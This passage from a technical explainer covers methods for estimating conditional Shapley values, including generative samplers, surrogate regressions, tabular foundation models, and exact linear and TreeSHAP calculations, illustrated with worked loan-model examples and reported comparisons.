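- The decoder, p, sees z and the known features and returns a distribution for the missing ones.

In training, we hide a random set of features in each row and adjust the three networks to maximize

E_q[log p(x_rest | z, x_S)] − KL(q(z | x, S) ‖ r(z | x_S))

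The first term is large when the decoder gives a high probability to the values we hid. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. This term trains the masked encoder to infer from the known features what the full encoder infers from the whole row. The objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the hidden values given the known ones, which is hard to calculate directly. After training, we no longer need the full encoder. We draw z from the masked encoder and then the missing features from the decoder.

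The decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each numerical feature, and a probability for each category of a categorical one. It draws the missing features independently once z is fixed, so z has to account for any relation among them that the known features don't explain. Olsen and colleagues point out that averaging over z gives a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions, which can approximate any smooth density. A network trained on a limited number of rows may fall well short of that. If z carries too little information, the generated features lose their relations with one another, as they do when we draw each missing feature separately.

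The choice of which features to hide in training also matters. By default, VAEAC hides each feature with a probability of one half. With 20 features, only 0.13% of the training examples then have three or fewer known features, although subsets of that size have 20% of the weight in the Shapley formula. Olsen and colleagues greatly improved VAEAC's performance on data with many features by using a non-uniform scheme to choose which features to hide.

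They also present the single network as an advantage over earlier methods, which they say train a different model for each of the 2^d subsets. The trees do, but the normal distribution and the Gaussian copula need only one set of means and covariances for all subsets.

Frye and colleagues had used a similar network a year earlier. Their decoder sees only z and reconstructs the entire row x′, including the known features:

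p̂(x′ | x_S) = ∫ p(x′ | z) r(z | x_S) dz

They trained it to maximize

E_q[log p(x′ | z)] − KL(q(z | x′) ‖ r(z | x_S)) − β KL(q(z | x′) ‖ p(z))

The last term keeps the full encoder's distribution close to a simple one, p(z), such as a standard normal, so that similar values of z produce similar rows. Frye and colleagues tuned the term's weight β, the number of latent variables and the size of the networks, choosing the values that gave the smallest squared difference between v(S) and f's full output on held-out data. They chose two latent variables for the abalone measurements and 16 for the handwritten digits.

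### Samples that contradict the known values

This decoder also reconstructs the known features, and it can change them because the training objective doesn't guarantee that a z drawn from the masked encoder will decode to their correct values. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and had it complete partly hidden images. The results differed from the originals in places that had not been hidden, including the colour of a truck's front and a dog's right ear.

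A small change to a known feature can reverse the model's prediction. The earlier model approves loans for incomes of at least $50,000, so if a decoder changes a known income of $50,500 to $49,800, the model rejects a loan it would certainly have approved.

A simple fix is to replace the decoder's version of the known features with their actual values before running f. But the generated features may fit the values that were replaced better than the actual ones. If the known pixels show the front of a red truck and the decoder has drawn a blue one, the result is a truck with a red front and a blue back. VAEAC's decoder avoids most of this problem because it takes the known features as input and generates only the missing ones, though how well the generated features fit the known ones still depends on the training.

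Yeh and colleagues describe another solution, which is to draw the missing values uniformly and weight each completed input by its probability density. This also keeps the known values fixed, but with many missing features nearly all the draws have negligible weights, so the effective sample size is tiny. Their objection is correct for the design they tested, but it doesn't apply to the other samplers:

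| Sampler | Types of features | Models to fit for ten features | Can change known values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Numerical | 1 | No |
| Gaussian copula | Numerical | 1 | No |
| Conditional inference trees | Numerical and categorical | 1,022 | No |
| Adversarial random forest | Numerical and categorical | 1 | No |
| VAEAC | Numerical and categorical | 1 | No |
| Frye and colleagues' autoencoder | Numerical and categorical | 1 | Yes, unless overwritten |

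### Images and text

In images the features are pixels, and no two photographs match on more than a few of them, so early methods sampled replacements that fit the surrounding image. In 2017, Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues removed one small square at a time from an image. They assumed that pixels depend mainly on their neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. This let them fit a normal distribution to patches slightly larger than the square, then draw the square's pixels given the border around it, using the same conditional formulas as for tables. The approach suits small gaps, but it can't do much for the subsets in a Shapley calculation that leave most of the image missing, because little of the border is left.

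Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues (2019) replaced the normal distribution with a neural network trained to fill holes in photographs. They searched for the smallest region that changes the classifier's answer when the network fills it in, or the smallest region that preserves the answer when the network fills in everything else. If the network replaces a duck with plausible water, the classifier's output shows what it would predict without the duck. But a network trained on many photographs of ducks on ponds might put another duck in the gap, and the output would then hardly change, even if the classifier relies heavily on those pixels. That result is a correct conditional average if ponds like this one nearly always have ducks, but it is wrong if the network adds ducks more often than they occur in such scenes.

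For text, Siwon Kim and colleagues (2020) used a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. They ran the classifier with each candidate word in place of the hidden one and weighted the outputs by the language model's probabilities. Suppose we hide the last word of "the film was great", and the language model gives "great" and "good" a probability of 0.4 each and "terrible" 0.2. If a sentiment classifier returns 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 for the three sentences, then

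v(S) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.75

and removing "great" lowers the output by 0.20. Deleting the word would instead leave "the film was", an unfinished sentence that may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

For one hidden word, the average is an exact sum over the language model's vocabulary. Two hidden words and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 900 million combinations, so we have to sample. A masked language model predicts each hidden word separately, so it could fill two gaps with "San York" if both "San Francisco" and "New York" fit the sentence. Filling the gaps one after another avoids this but takes more runs of the model. The explanation also depends on the language model, so if that model underestimates how often reviewers write "terrible", "great" will seem to matter less than it does.

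The computation required is another obstacle. Yeh and colleagues estimate that sampling takes 10 to 100 runs of f for each v(S), compared with one for methods that use a single baseline. In their experiments on photographs, computing Shapley values for one image took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card with one run per subset. With 10 to 100 runs per subset, it would take 5 to 50 hours. They left the sampling methods out of these experiments because they required too much computation.

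### Does a fitted distribution hide the lack of data?

With exact matching, we can tell when there are too few matches by counting them. A fitted distribution produces as many draws as we ask for, even where there are no data, so one can object that it hides the shortage behind an assumption. The usual standard error doesn't reveal this problem because it measures only the error from using a finite number of draws. In the example of the number and its square, 10,000 draws from the fitted normal distribution give an estimate of about 1 with a standard error of 0.014, but the right answer is 4. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that neither shapr nor xplainfi, a software package from 2026, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances it calculates.

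Every method has to assume something when no row in the data matches the known features. The marginal average treats the known and missing features as independent, which is usually a stronger assumption than a straight-line relation. In Aas and colleagues' ten-feature test, the normal distribution had about a third of the marginal method's error, even though the features were skewed. But assuming a straight-line relation can also be worse than assuming none. If savings rise with age until retirement and then fall, a line fitted mostly to working people will give a 90-year-old more savings than anyone younger, when the overall average might be much closer to the true amount.

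More flexible samplers assume less but need more data. Yeh and colleagues tested this with three independent normal features and the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which doesn't use the third feature. They explained an input with the values 3, −3 and 10, the last of which was far outside the usual range. They estimated the distribution by placing a normal distribution around each training row, with the same spread as the one that had generated the data. With about 1,000 rows, the unused feature still got more credit than the other two did on average, and its credit fell to nearly zero only with more than 10,000 rows. Fitting a single normal distribution to the same data would have given correlations close to zero, and so little credit to the third feature, even with 1,000 rows.

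We can test a sampler on rows we left out of the fit. We hide some of their values, draw replacements many times, and check whether the hidden values fall within the middle 90% of the draws about 90% of the time. We can also train a classifier to distinguish completed rows from real ones. If it succeeds, the sampler has missed something about the data. A sampler can pass both tests and still be wrong for an unusual x*, since there may be no held-out rows like it.

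In their 2023 comparison, Olsen and colleagues recommend formulas such as the normal distribution when they describe the data almost correctly. When the distribution is unknown, as with most real data, they recommend either a flexible sampler such as the trees or VAEAC, or a regression model that predicts v(S). *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) included the normal distribution, the Gaussian copula, the trees and VAEAC in its tests, so researchers still compare new methods for tables against these samplers. The samplers can be slow; in those tests, VAEAC took five and a half days to explain predictions for 162 people from census data with 14 features.

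Part of that computation can be shared between models. The fitted distribution depends only on the data, so we can use one sampler to explain every model that takes the same features. Frye and colleagues call this approach flexible but untargeted. The sampler has to learn how all the features vary, including those that f ignores, although we only need f's average output. We can avoid the extra work by training a model to predict that average directly, but we have to retrain it for each new f.

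## Learning the conditional average by regression

Instead of drawing the missing values, we can train a regression to return v(S) directly. This works because the conditional average is the best prediction of f(x) from the known features when we judge predictions by their squared error. For any guess c,

E[(f(X) − c)² | X_S = x*_S] = Var(f(X) | X_S = x*_S) + (v(S) − c)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the output among cases that match x* on the known features. It doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = v(S). In the loan data, four of the five applicants with a job have an output of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.3. Guessing the mean of these outputs, 0.78, gives an average squared error of 0.0576, compared with 0.09 for guessing the marginal average, 0.60.

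So we can run f once on each training row and fit a regression that predicts these outputs from the known features. We don't have to model how the missing features are distributed. In the earlier example of a number and its square, the fitted normal distribution gave an estimate of 1, but a regression that can fit a curve gets the right answer, 4, from the same rows.

Minimizing the absolute error would give the median output, which is 0.9 for applicants with a job, instead of the conditional average. Covert and colleagues prove that minimizing cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also gives the conditional average.

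Regression needs far fewer runs of f than sampling does. In one of Olsen and colleagues' experiments, with eight features and 250 predictions to explain, the sampling methods that used 250 draws per subset ran f 15,875,000 times. The regression methods ran f 1,000 times, once for each training row.

### A separate regression for each subset

The simplest approach is to fit a separate regression for every S, using only the columns in S. We already know v(S) for the empty set and the full set, so d features need 2^d − 2 regressions, or 1,022 for ten features.

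These regressions predict f's output rather than the actual outcome, which the separate models in the earliest methods predicted. They therefore include f's errors, as an explanation of f should.

The regression has to be flexible enough to fit v(S), which can have a different shape from f. Suppose a model multiplies two normal features that have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If we know only the first feature, x₁, the conditional average is 0.8x₁², which is 3.2 when x₁ = 2. A straight line fitted to the outputs would predict 0.8 for every x₁, because the curve falls on one side of zero as much as it rises on the other.

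Covert and colleagues expect separate models to give the best approximation, since each has a fairly simple task, but data with many features would require too many models.

### One surrogate for all subsets

The other design trains a single regression, the surrogate, for all subsets at once. Most regressions need a fixed number of inputs, so Olsen and colleagues replace each missing value with zero and add a flag for each feature, which is 1 if the feature is missing. With three features, one training row x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) becomes six masked rows:

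| Known features | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Flag 1 | Flag 2 | Flag 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | f(x) |
| 2 | 0 | x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | f(x) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | f(x) |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | f(x) |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ | 0 | x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | f(x) |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | x₂ | x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | f(x) |

The flags distinguish a real zero from a missing value. Without them, if we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 in the loan data, the values (1, 0) could describe an applicant who has a job and doesn't own a home, or one who has a job and whose home ownership is unknown. The right answer is 0.3 for the first applicant and 0.78 for the second. Frye and colleagues avoid the flags by replacing missing values with −1, which never occurs in their data.

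A thousand training rows with eight features become 254,000 masked rows, and with 16 features they become more than 65 million. Neural-network surrogates therefore use random subsets instead of the full list. They minimize

L(g) = E_x E_S [ (f(x) − g(x_S))² ]

The loss compares f's output on a complete training row with the surrogate g's output on the same row after the features outside a random subset S are hidden. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same loss when the conditional distribution has no usable formula.

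The best output for each S is v(S), so the way we draw subsets doesn't change the ideal surrogate, as long as every subset has some chance of being drawn. It does affect which subsets a network of limited size handles most accurately. Frye and colleagues draw each subset with its weight in the Shapley formula. We can do this by putting the features in random order, picking one at random, and keeping those before it, which makes every size from 0 to d − 1 equally likely. Olsen and colleagues instead hide each feature with a probability of one half, and pair each masked row with a copy that hides the opposite features. With eight features, a quarter of the draws in the first scheme have at most one known feature, compared with 3.5% in the second. *FastSHAP* (2021), which trains another network to return the attributions, makes very small and very large subsets more likely when training its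 surrogate.

The random choice of which features to hide must not depend on the row's values. If we hid home ownership only for applicants without a home, every row with job shown and home ownership hidden would have a target of 0.3 or 0.1, and the surrogate would estimate v({job}) as 0.3 instead of 0.78. Covert and colleagues point out a weakness of this kind in L2X, a method that chooses the most informative features for each input. A later method, REAL-X, corrects it.

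### Surrogate against sampler

Frye and colleagues compared their surrogate, a neural network, with their autoencoder, which draws the missing features. They measured the mean squared difference between the estimated v(S) and f's full output on held-out rows:

| Data | Marginal average | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
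| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

None of these figures could reach zero, because the known features don't fully determine f's output. Each is the sum of an unavoidable part, which is the same for every method on the same data, and the mean squared error of v(S). For the drug data, exact matching estimates the unavoidable part at 0.0436. Subtracting this from each figure and taking the square root gives a typical error in v(S) of about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the autoencoder and 0.14 for the marginal average. The unavoidable part is unknown for the other three datasets, so for those the table shows only which method's v(S) was more accurate.

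The surrogate's error also varied less when Frye and colleagues repeated the training ten times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the autoencoder. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model runs to reach the same standard error, because each run returns an average, whereas the outputs of f on completed inputs still have to be averaged.

The surrogate had an advantage in this test because its training minimizes the quantity in the table. The result isn't circular, though, because that quantity also measures the distance from the conditional average. But the test doesn't show that surrogates are more accurate than samplers in general, because it included only one sampler, and that sampler can change the known features.

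Retraining the surrogate for each new f can be slow. Yeh and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on one graphics card to train a surrogate for a classifier that sorts photographs into 50 categories.

### Regression without training

A tabular foundation model can do the regression without any new training. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. Its developers trained it in advance on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given a table of rows with known outcomes, called its context, it predicts the outcomes of new rows in a single pass, without changing its weights. To estimate v(S), we put f's outputs in the outcome column.

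*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests several ways of doing this. The separate approach, which was the most accurate in those tests, includes only the known features in the context. To find v({job}), we supply the job column and the model's outputs, and ask for the output of an applicant with a job. Each subset needs its own context, but changing the context takes no training.

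The direct approach uses the complete table as context for every subset and leaves the missing features blank in the new row. TabPFN accepts blanks, but here they fall in columns that are otherwise complete. This approach did badly, probably because the artificial datasets contained few cases with a whole column missing.

The augmented approach also puts blanks in the context. For each subset S of the features, it takes L random training rows and blanks out the features outside S. The version of TabPFN in these tests accepts 50,000 rows by default, so with d features, (2^d − 2)L can be at most 50,000. That allows 196 rows per subset with eight features but only three with 14. Making a separate context for each subset size allows more rows per subset, such as 714 when four of eight features are known.

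### Can a surrogate memorize its training rows?

Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate gives the same estimates as exact matching if it is flexible enough to minimize its training error exactly. For example, five masked rows in the loan data have a job and an unknown home. These rows are identical, so the surrogate must return the same number for all of them, and the number with the smallest squared error is the mean of their targets, 0.78. With the exact-income column from the earlier example, only one masked row has the applicant's income and no other known value. The output with the smallest error for that row is f(x*), so the surrogate has the same fault as exact matching.

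They illustrate this with the same simulation they used to test samplers. The features are independent, the model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the input is (3, −3, 10), so the true conditional attributions are 30, 30 and 0. The surrogate was a nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outputs of the most similar rows. Even with 100,000 rows, far more than the sampler needed, the third feature, which the model doesn't use, received a larger attribution than the average of the other two.

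The explained input is one of the rows, and no other row has a third value near 10, so when only that feature is known, the surrogate returns about f(x*) = 60 instead of 0. Suppose its values for the first two features are correct and it returns 60 whenever the third is known. The Shapley formula then gives 15 to each of the first two features and 30 to the third.

The proof applies to any regression allowed to fit its training data perfectly, and the same argument would show that f itself can memorize outcomes. Modellers prevent this with regularization, which penalizes complicated fits, and by choosing the settings that do best on held-out rows. Yeh and colleagues accept that a strongly regularized surrogate need not reproduce exact matching. Frye and colleagues chose the size and learning rate of their networks by held-out error. Their result on the drug data doesn't show whether this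 prevented memorizing, because exact matching works well there too. The abalone data are a better test because few animals share several precise measurements, so exact matching finds no rows for most subsets of a new animal's features. The surrogate's error on new animals was less than a third of the marginal average's, so it must have learned relations that carry over to them.

Partial memorization is harder to avoid. A surrogate that Yeh and colleagues trained on census data had a squared error of 0.0136 on its training rows and 0.0278 on held-out ones. If x* is in the training set, such a surrogate gives values of v(S) that are too close to f(x*), as exact matching does when x* matches itself. We can avoid this error by training the surrogate without the inputs we want to explain.

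Validation gives less assurance about outliers. In the simulation, held-out rows would show that the third feature is irrelevant over its usual range. When only the third feature is known, a straight line fitted to 1,000 rows, including the outlier, would return about 5 on average, and one fitted to 100,000 rows would return almost 0. Both are much better than 60, but they rely on the pattern continuing as far as 10, where there are no other rows to check it.

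Yeh and colleagues also object that the surrogate depends on f only through its outputs on the training rows, so changing f anywhere else leaves the explanation the same. This is the right behavior for inputs that never occur, because the true conditional average ignores them too. It is a limitation for inputs that occur but are missing from the training data. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone with an income between $41,000 and $41,200, and one applicant in a thousand is in that range. A sample of 1,000 rows has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and no regression on those rows could then detect the rejections. A sampler would draw some incomes in the range and run f on them. We can give the surrogate the same information by running f on more applicants and training on the results. These can be recent applicants or artificial ones drawn from a fitted distribution, because we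 don't need to know whether they repaid their loans.

A low held-out error also doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. Yeh and colleagues built a bias towards one sex into an income model, then deliberately altered its surrogate in regions with little data. The attribution to sex fell by more than half, while the held-out error went from 0.0278 to 0.0277. Changes to a surrogate can be hard to detect from this error because most of it is usually unavoidable. If a surrogate is otherwise accurate, shifting every v(S) by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to its squared error, and an accidental shift of that size would be just as hard to notice as a deliberate one.

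### Predictions when inputs are really missing

Sometimes a model has to make predictions without all its inputs. For example, a hospital's model may use a blood test that a patient hasn't had. The hospital can impute the result, or fill in a plausible value, and run the full model, or it can use a reduced model trained without the blood test. Maytal Saar-Tsechansky and Foster Provost compared these approaches in 2007. Imputing many values and averaging the predictions is the same as the sampling approach to v(S). A reduced model is like a separate regression, except that it is trained on actual outcomes instead of f's outputs.

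That difference matters when f is wrong. Suppose the loan model gives homeowners without a job a 0.5 chance of repaying when only 20% of them repay, and its other outputs are correct. A reduced model that uses only home ownership would return (4 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.76 for a homeowner, while a regression on f's outputs returns 0.82. The lender should use 0.76 to decide on a loan and 0.82 to explain the model.

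Outcomes are also noisier than outputs. Among applicants with a job, the model's output has a variance of 0.058. If its probabilities are right, the outcome, coded as 1 for repaid and 0 for not, has a variance of 0.17. A reduced model fit to outcomes therefore needs about three times as many rows as a regression fit to outputs to estimate the average as precisely. But a hospital needs reduced models only for the tests that patients often lack, whereas the Shapley formula uses every subset of the features.

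A developer who hasn't yet trained f can avoid needing a surrogate by hiding random features during training, so that f learns to predict the outcome from any subset of features. Covert and colleagues prove that if a model trained this way minimizes its expected loss exactly, its prediction from the known features is the conditional average of its predictions from all the features. As with a surrogate, the choice of features to hide must not depend on the row's values. INVASE, one of the methods that train this way, doesn't meet this condition.

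A real model won't reach the exact minimum, and nothing in its training compares its partial predictions with its full ones. It might return 0.79 for a homeowner whose job status is unknown, although its full predictions for homeowners average 0.82. If the lender accepts incomplete applications, that applicant's actual score is 0.79.

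## Exact calculation for linear models and decision trees

For linear models and decision trees, we can often calculate Shapley values exactly, without sampling or going through every subset of features. A linear model adds up the effects of its features. A decision tree has one value per leaf, so we can work through the leaves instead of the subsets.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results:

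f(x) = b + β_1 x_1 + … + β_d x_d

Let μ_j be the mean of feature j over the background rows. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the marginal average is

v(S) = b + Σ_{j in S} β_j x*_j + Σ_{j not in S} β_j μ_j

Adding feature i to S replaces β_i μ_i with β_i x*_i and leaves everything else the same. The change doesn't depend on S, and the Shapley weights add up to 1, so

φ_i = β_i (x*_i − μ_i)

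If a model adds 0.004 to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $70,000 when the mean is $50,000, income contributes 0.004 × 20 = 0.08. In a logistic regression, the formula holds for the sum, which is the log-odds, but not for the probability, which the model calculates by passing the sum through an S-shaped curve.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, derived a conditional version for normally distributed features. A linear model's average output is its output at the average input, so v(S) requires only the means of the missing features given the known ones. With normal features, these means shift in proportion to how far the known features are from their own means. Each attribution is therefore a weighted sum of those distances:

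φ_i = Σ_j c_ij (x*_j − μ_j)

The weights c_ij depend on the coefficients and the covariances but not on x*.

In one of their simulations, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every value in x* is 1. If the features are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3 under either average. With a correlation of 0.8 between the second and third features, the conditional attributions become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. For any x*, the second feature's conditional attribution is 3.2x₂ − 0.8x₃, so raising the third feature lowers it, even though the model just adds the two.

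Calculating the weights for d features takes a matrix inversion for each subset, or about d³ × 2^d steps. With 20 features, this means about a million inversions, and with 40, about a trillion. We only need to calculate the weights once, and each explanation then takes a few multiplications. If there are too many features to calculate the weights exactly, we can estimate them from a random sample of feature orders and use the estimates for every input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that these estimates converged more slowly when correlations were stronger.

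The method uses only the features' conditional means, so it is exact whenever those means are linear in the known features. They always are for two yes/no features, but the method fails when one feature is the square of the other. Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey describes the method as biased unless the features are jointly normal, which is a stricter condition than necessary.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

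TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, has two modes. The interventional mode calculates the marginal average exactly for a given set of background rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes it under the name Independent Tree SHAP.

We can draw the loan model as a tree that splits on the job first and then, on both branches, on the home. For x* and one background row, the calculation goes as follows:

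1. Start at the top. Where x* and the background row would take the same branch, take it.
2. Where they would take different branches, take both. Mark the feature "known" on the branch x* takes and "missing" on the other.
3. If a later split uses a marked feature, follow x* if the mark is "known" and the background row if it is "missing".
4. At each leaf, let c be its value, a the number of features marked known, and b the number marked missing. Add c(a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! to the attribution of each feature marked known, and subtract c a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)! from that of each feature marked missing.

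The spliced input for S lands in a leaf exactly when S contains all the features marked "known" there and none of those marked "missing". As we add features in a random order, the input enters the leaf when we add the last "known" feature, as long as we haven't already added a "missing" one. It leaves when we add the first "missing" feature. Each fraction in step 4 is the share of orders in which a particular feature makes the input enter or leave the leaf.

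For a background row with neither a job nor a home, x* and the row disagree at every split:

| Leaf value | Marked known | Marked missing | Added to job | Added to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Job, home | None | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | Job | Home | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | Home | Job | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | None | Job, home | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Averaging over all ten rows gives the marginal attributions, 0.16 and 0.26. For a forest or a boosted model, we do this for each tree and combine the attributions the way the model combines its trees' outputs. The running time is proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the number of background rows. A model with 1,000 trees of 64 leaves each and 100 background rows needs at most 6.4 million leaf visits, however many features it has.

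The result is exact only for the rows we supply. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) notes that the software uses at most 100 background rows, so some sampling error remains.

Faster algorithms make it practical to use more rows. Liu and colleagues describe one, published by Zern and colleagues in 2023, that sends all the background rows through the tree together. For a tree of depth 6, 10,000 background rows and 1,000 predictions, their cost formulas give about 5 million steps for that algorithm and 3.8 billion for interventional TreeSHAP, ignoring constant factors. Liu and colleagues' own method, FastPD, also returns v(S) itself:

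v(S) = Σ_m c_m × [1 if x*_S fits leaf m, otherwise 0] × (share of background rows whose missing features fit leaf m)

Here c_m is the leaf's value. FastPD calculates the shares once, stores them in the tree and looks them up for each new x*. For v({job}), the leaves with values 0.9 and 0.3 match the given job, and each requires a home status that half of the rows have, so v({job}) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

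Some trees don't need background rows. CatBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, builds symmetric trees, in which every split at the same depth applies the same test. The loan tree is also symmetric. Its leaf counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4 give the joint distribution of the test results, which is all that's needed to calculate the marginal average. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to calculate marginal attributions over the whole training set from numbers stored in the model.

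### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the other mode as a way to estimate the conditional average. At a split on a known feature, it takes the same branch as x*. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows that reached the split. C4.5, Ross Quinlan's 1993 decision-tree program, classified cases with missing values the same way.

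Going through the tree separately for every subset of features would take too long. Lundberg and colleagues instead send all the subsets down together and track what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. They keep the sizes apart because a subset's Shapley weight depends on its size. The running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took 0.08 seconds. This mode needs no background rows because the tree stores the training counts. According to Liu and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM use this version.

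On the loan tree, if we know only about the job, we take the "yes" branch. Four of the five training rows there own a home, so

v({job}) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

which is the conditional average. If we know only about the home, we reach the job split first and follow both branches with weights of one half:

v({home}) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

This is the marginal average. Knowing that the applicant owns a home makes a job more likely, but the calculation has already weighted the job branches before it uses the home. A known feature can change the weights only at splits below it. The attributions are

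φ_job = ½(0.78 − 0.48) + ½(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.25

φ_home = ½(0.70 − 0.48) + ½(0.90 − 0.78) = 0.17

The job now ranks first, although both the marginal and the conditional average rank the home first. A tree that splits on the home first makes the same predictions but gets a very different explanation:

| Method | v({job}) | v({home}) | Attribution to job | Attribution to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
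| Marginal average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Conditional average | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Path-dependent, job first | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Path-dependent, home first | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

More data would not help, because ten million applicants in the same proportions would give the same numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that trees with identical predictions can have different path-dependent values, and that these values do not always approach the marginal values as the data grow. Filom and colleagues show that they do not always approach the conditional values either. The problem disappears when the features are independent, because the share of rows taking each branch then doesn't depend on the splits above.

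Averaging many trees can cancel some of the error. A forest with equal numbers of the two loan trees would attribute 0.175 to the job and 0.245 to the home, halfway between the marginal and the conditional attributions. But if one feature predicts the outcome best, most trees will split on it early, so less of the error will cancel.

Frye and colleagues saw this in their random forest for the drug-use data. The path-dependent values roughly tracked the marginal ones, but were larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others. They concluded that the path-dependent mode is not a way to estimate the conditional average. Aas and colleagues' ten-feature test supports this, since TreeSHAP's error was almost the same as the marginal average's. The interventional mode calculates marginal attributions exactly, so there is little reason to approximate them with the path-dependent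 mode unless speed matters more than accuracy.

### Corrected estimators for trees

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proposed two estimators that use the tree's leaves but don't depend on the order of its splits. Both start from an exact formula for the conditional average:

v(S) = Σ_m c_m P(leaf m | X_S = x*_S)

The Discrete estimator calculates the share of matching rows in each leaf. This gives the same v(S) as exact matching, so it has the same high variance when few rows match, as *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) notes. Amoukou and colleagues divide continuous features into ten bins to get more matches, but five such features still have 100,000 combinations of bins.

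The Leaf estimator loosens the match. It considers only the leaves that x* could reach given its known features, and gives each one the weight

w_m = (training rows in leaf m) / (training rows whose known features fit leaf m)

Each leaf uses a different condition, so the weights may not add up to 1, and the method then divides them by their total. In effect, the tree's split points determine how close two values must be to count as a match. On the loan data, v({home}) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, the correct conditional average, whichever feature the tree splits on first.

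Amoukou and colleagues compared path-dependent TreeSHAP with the Leaf estimator on 10,000 artificial rows of five normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, and a random forest trained on a linear outcome. They knew the distribution, so they could calculate the true conditional attributions for 1,000 new cases. The relative error, summed over the five features, averaged 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. Attributions close to zero inflate relative errors, but the Leaf estimator also identified the three highest and three lowest attributions correctly more often (94% against 86%). When they varied the correlation, TreeSHAP did well with independent features but became less accurate than the Leaf estimator as the dependence grew.

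The Leaf estimator is slower than TreeSHAP, taking 64 seconds rather than 3.3 for 1,000 predictions on census data, and its running time can double with each extra level of tree depth. It also always gives zero credit to a feature the tree never splits on, because every value of that feature fits every leaf. The true conditional average would give such a feature credit if it were correlated with the ones the tree uses. Amoukou and colleagues argue that the estimator converges to the right answer, but they assume that the leaves shrink in every direction, which can't happen along a feature the tree never splits on.

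They also correct a common way of handling categorical features. TreeSHAP users often give each category its own 0/1 column and add up the columns' attributions. This sum generally differs from the attribution the original feature would get, and in their examples it often had the wrong sign. They instead treat the columns as a single feature, so that all of them are known or all are missing.

### When exact calculation is feasible

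An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as d³. Going through all 2^d subsets takes longer than polynomial time. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) identifies which combinations of model and data distribution allow exact Shapley values to be computed in polynomial time.

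They first assume that all the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional averages are equal. They prove that we can then calculate a model's Shapley values in polynomial time if and only if we can calculate its average output in polynomial time. We can easily get the average output from the Shapley values, because they add up to f(x*) minus that average.

For the other direction, suppose we fix each feature at its value in x* with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. The average output E_z is then a mixture of the v(S) for all subsets:

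(1 + z)^d E_z = V_0 + V_1 z + V_2 z² + … + V_d z^d

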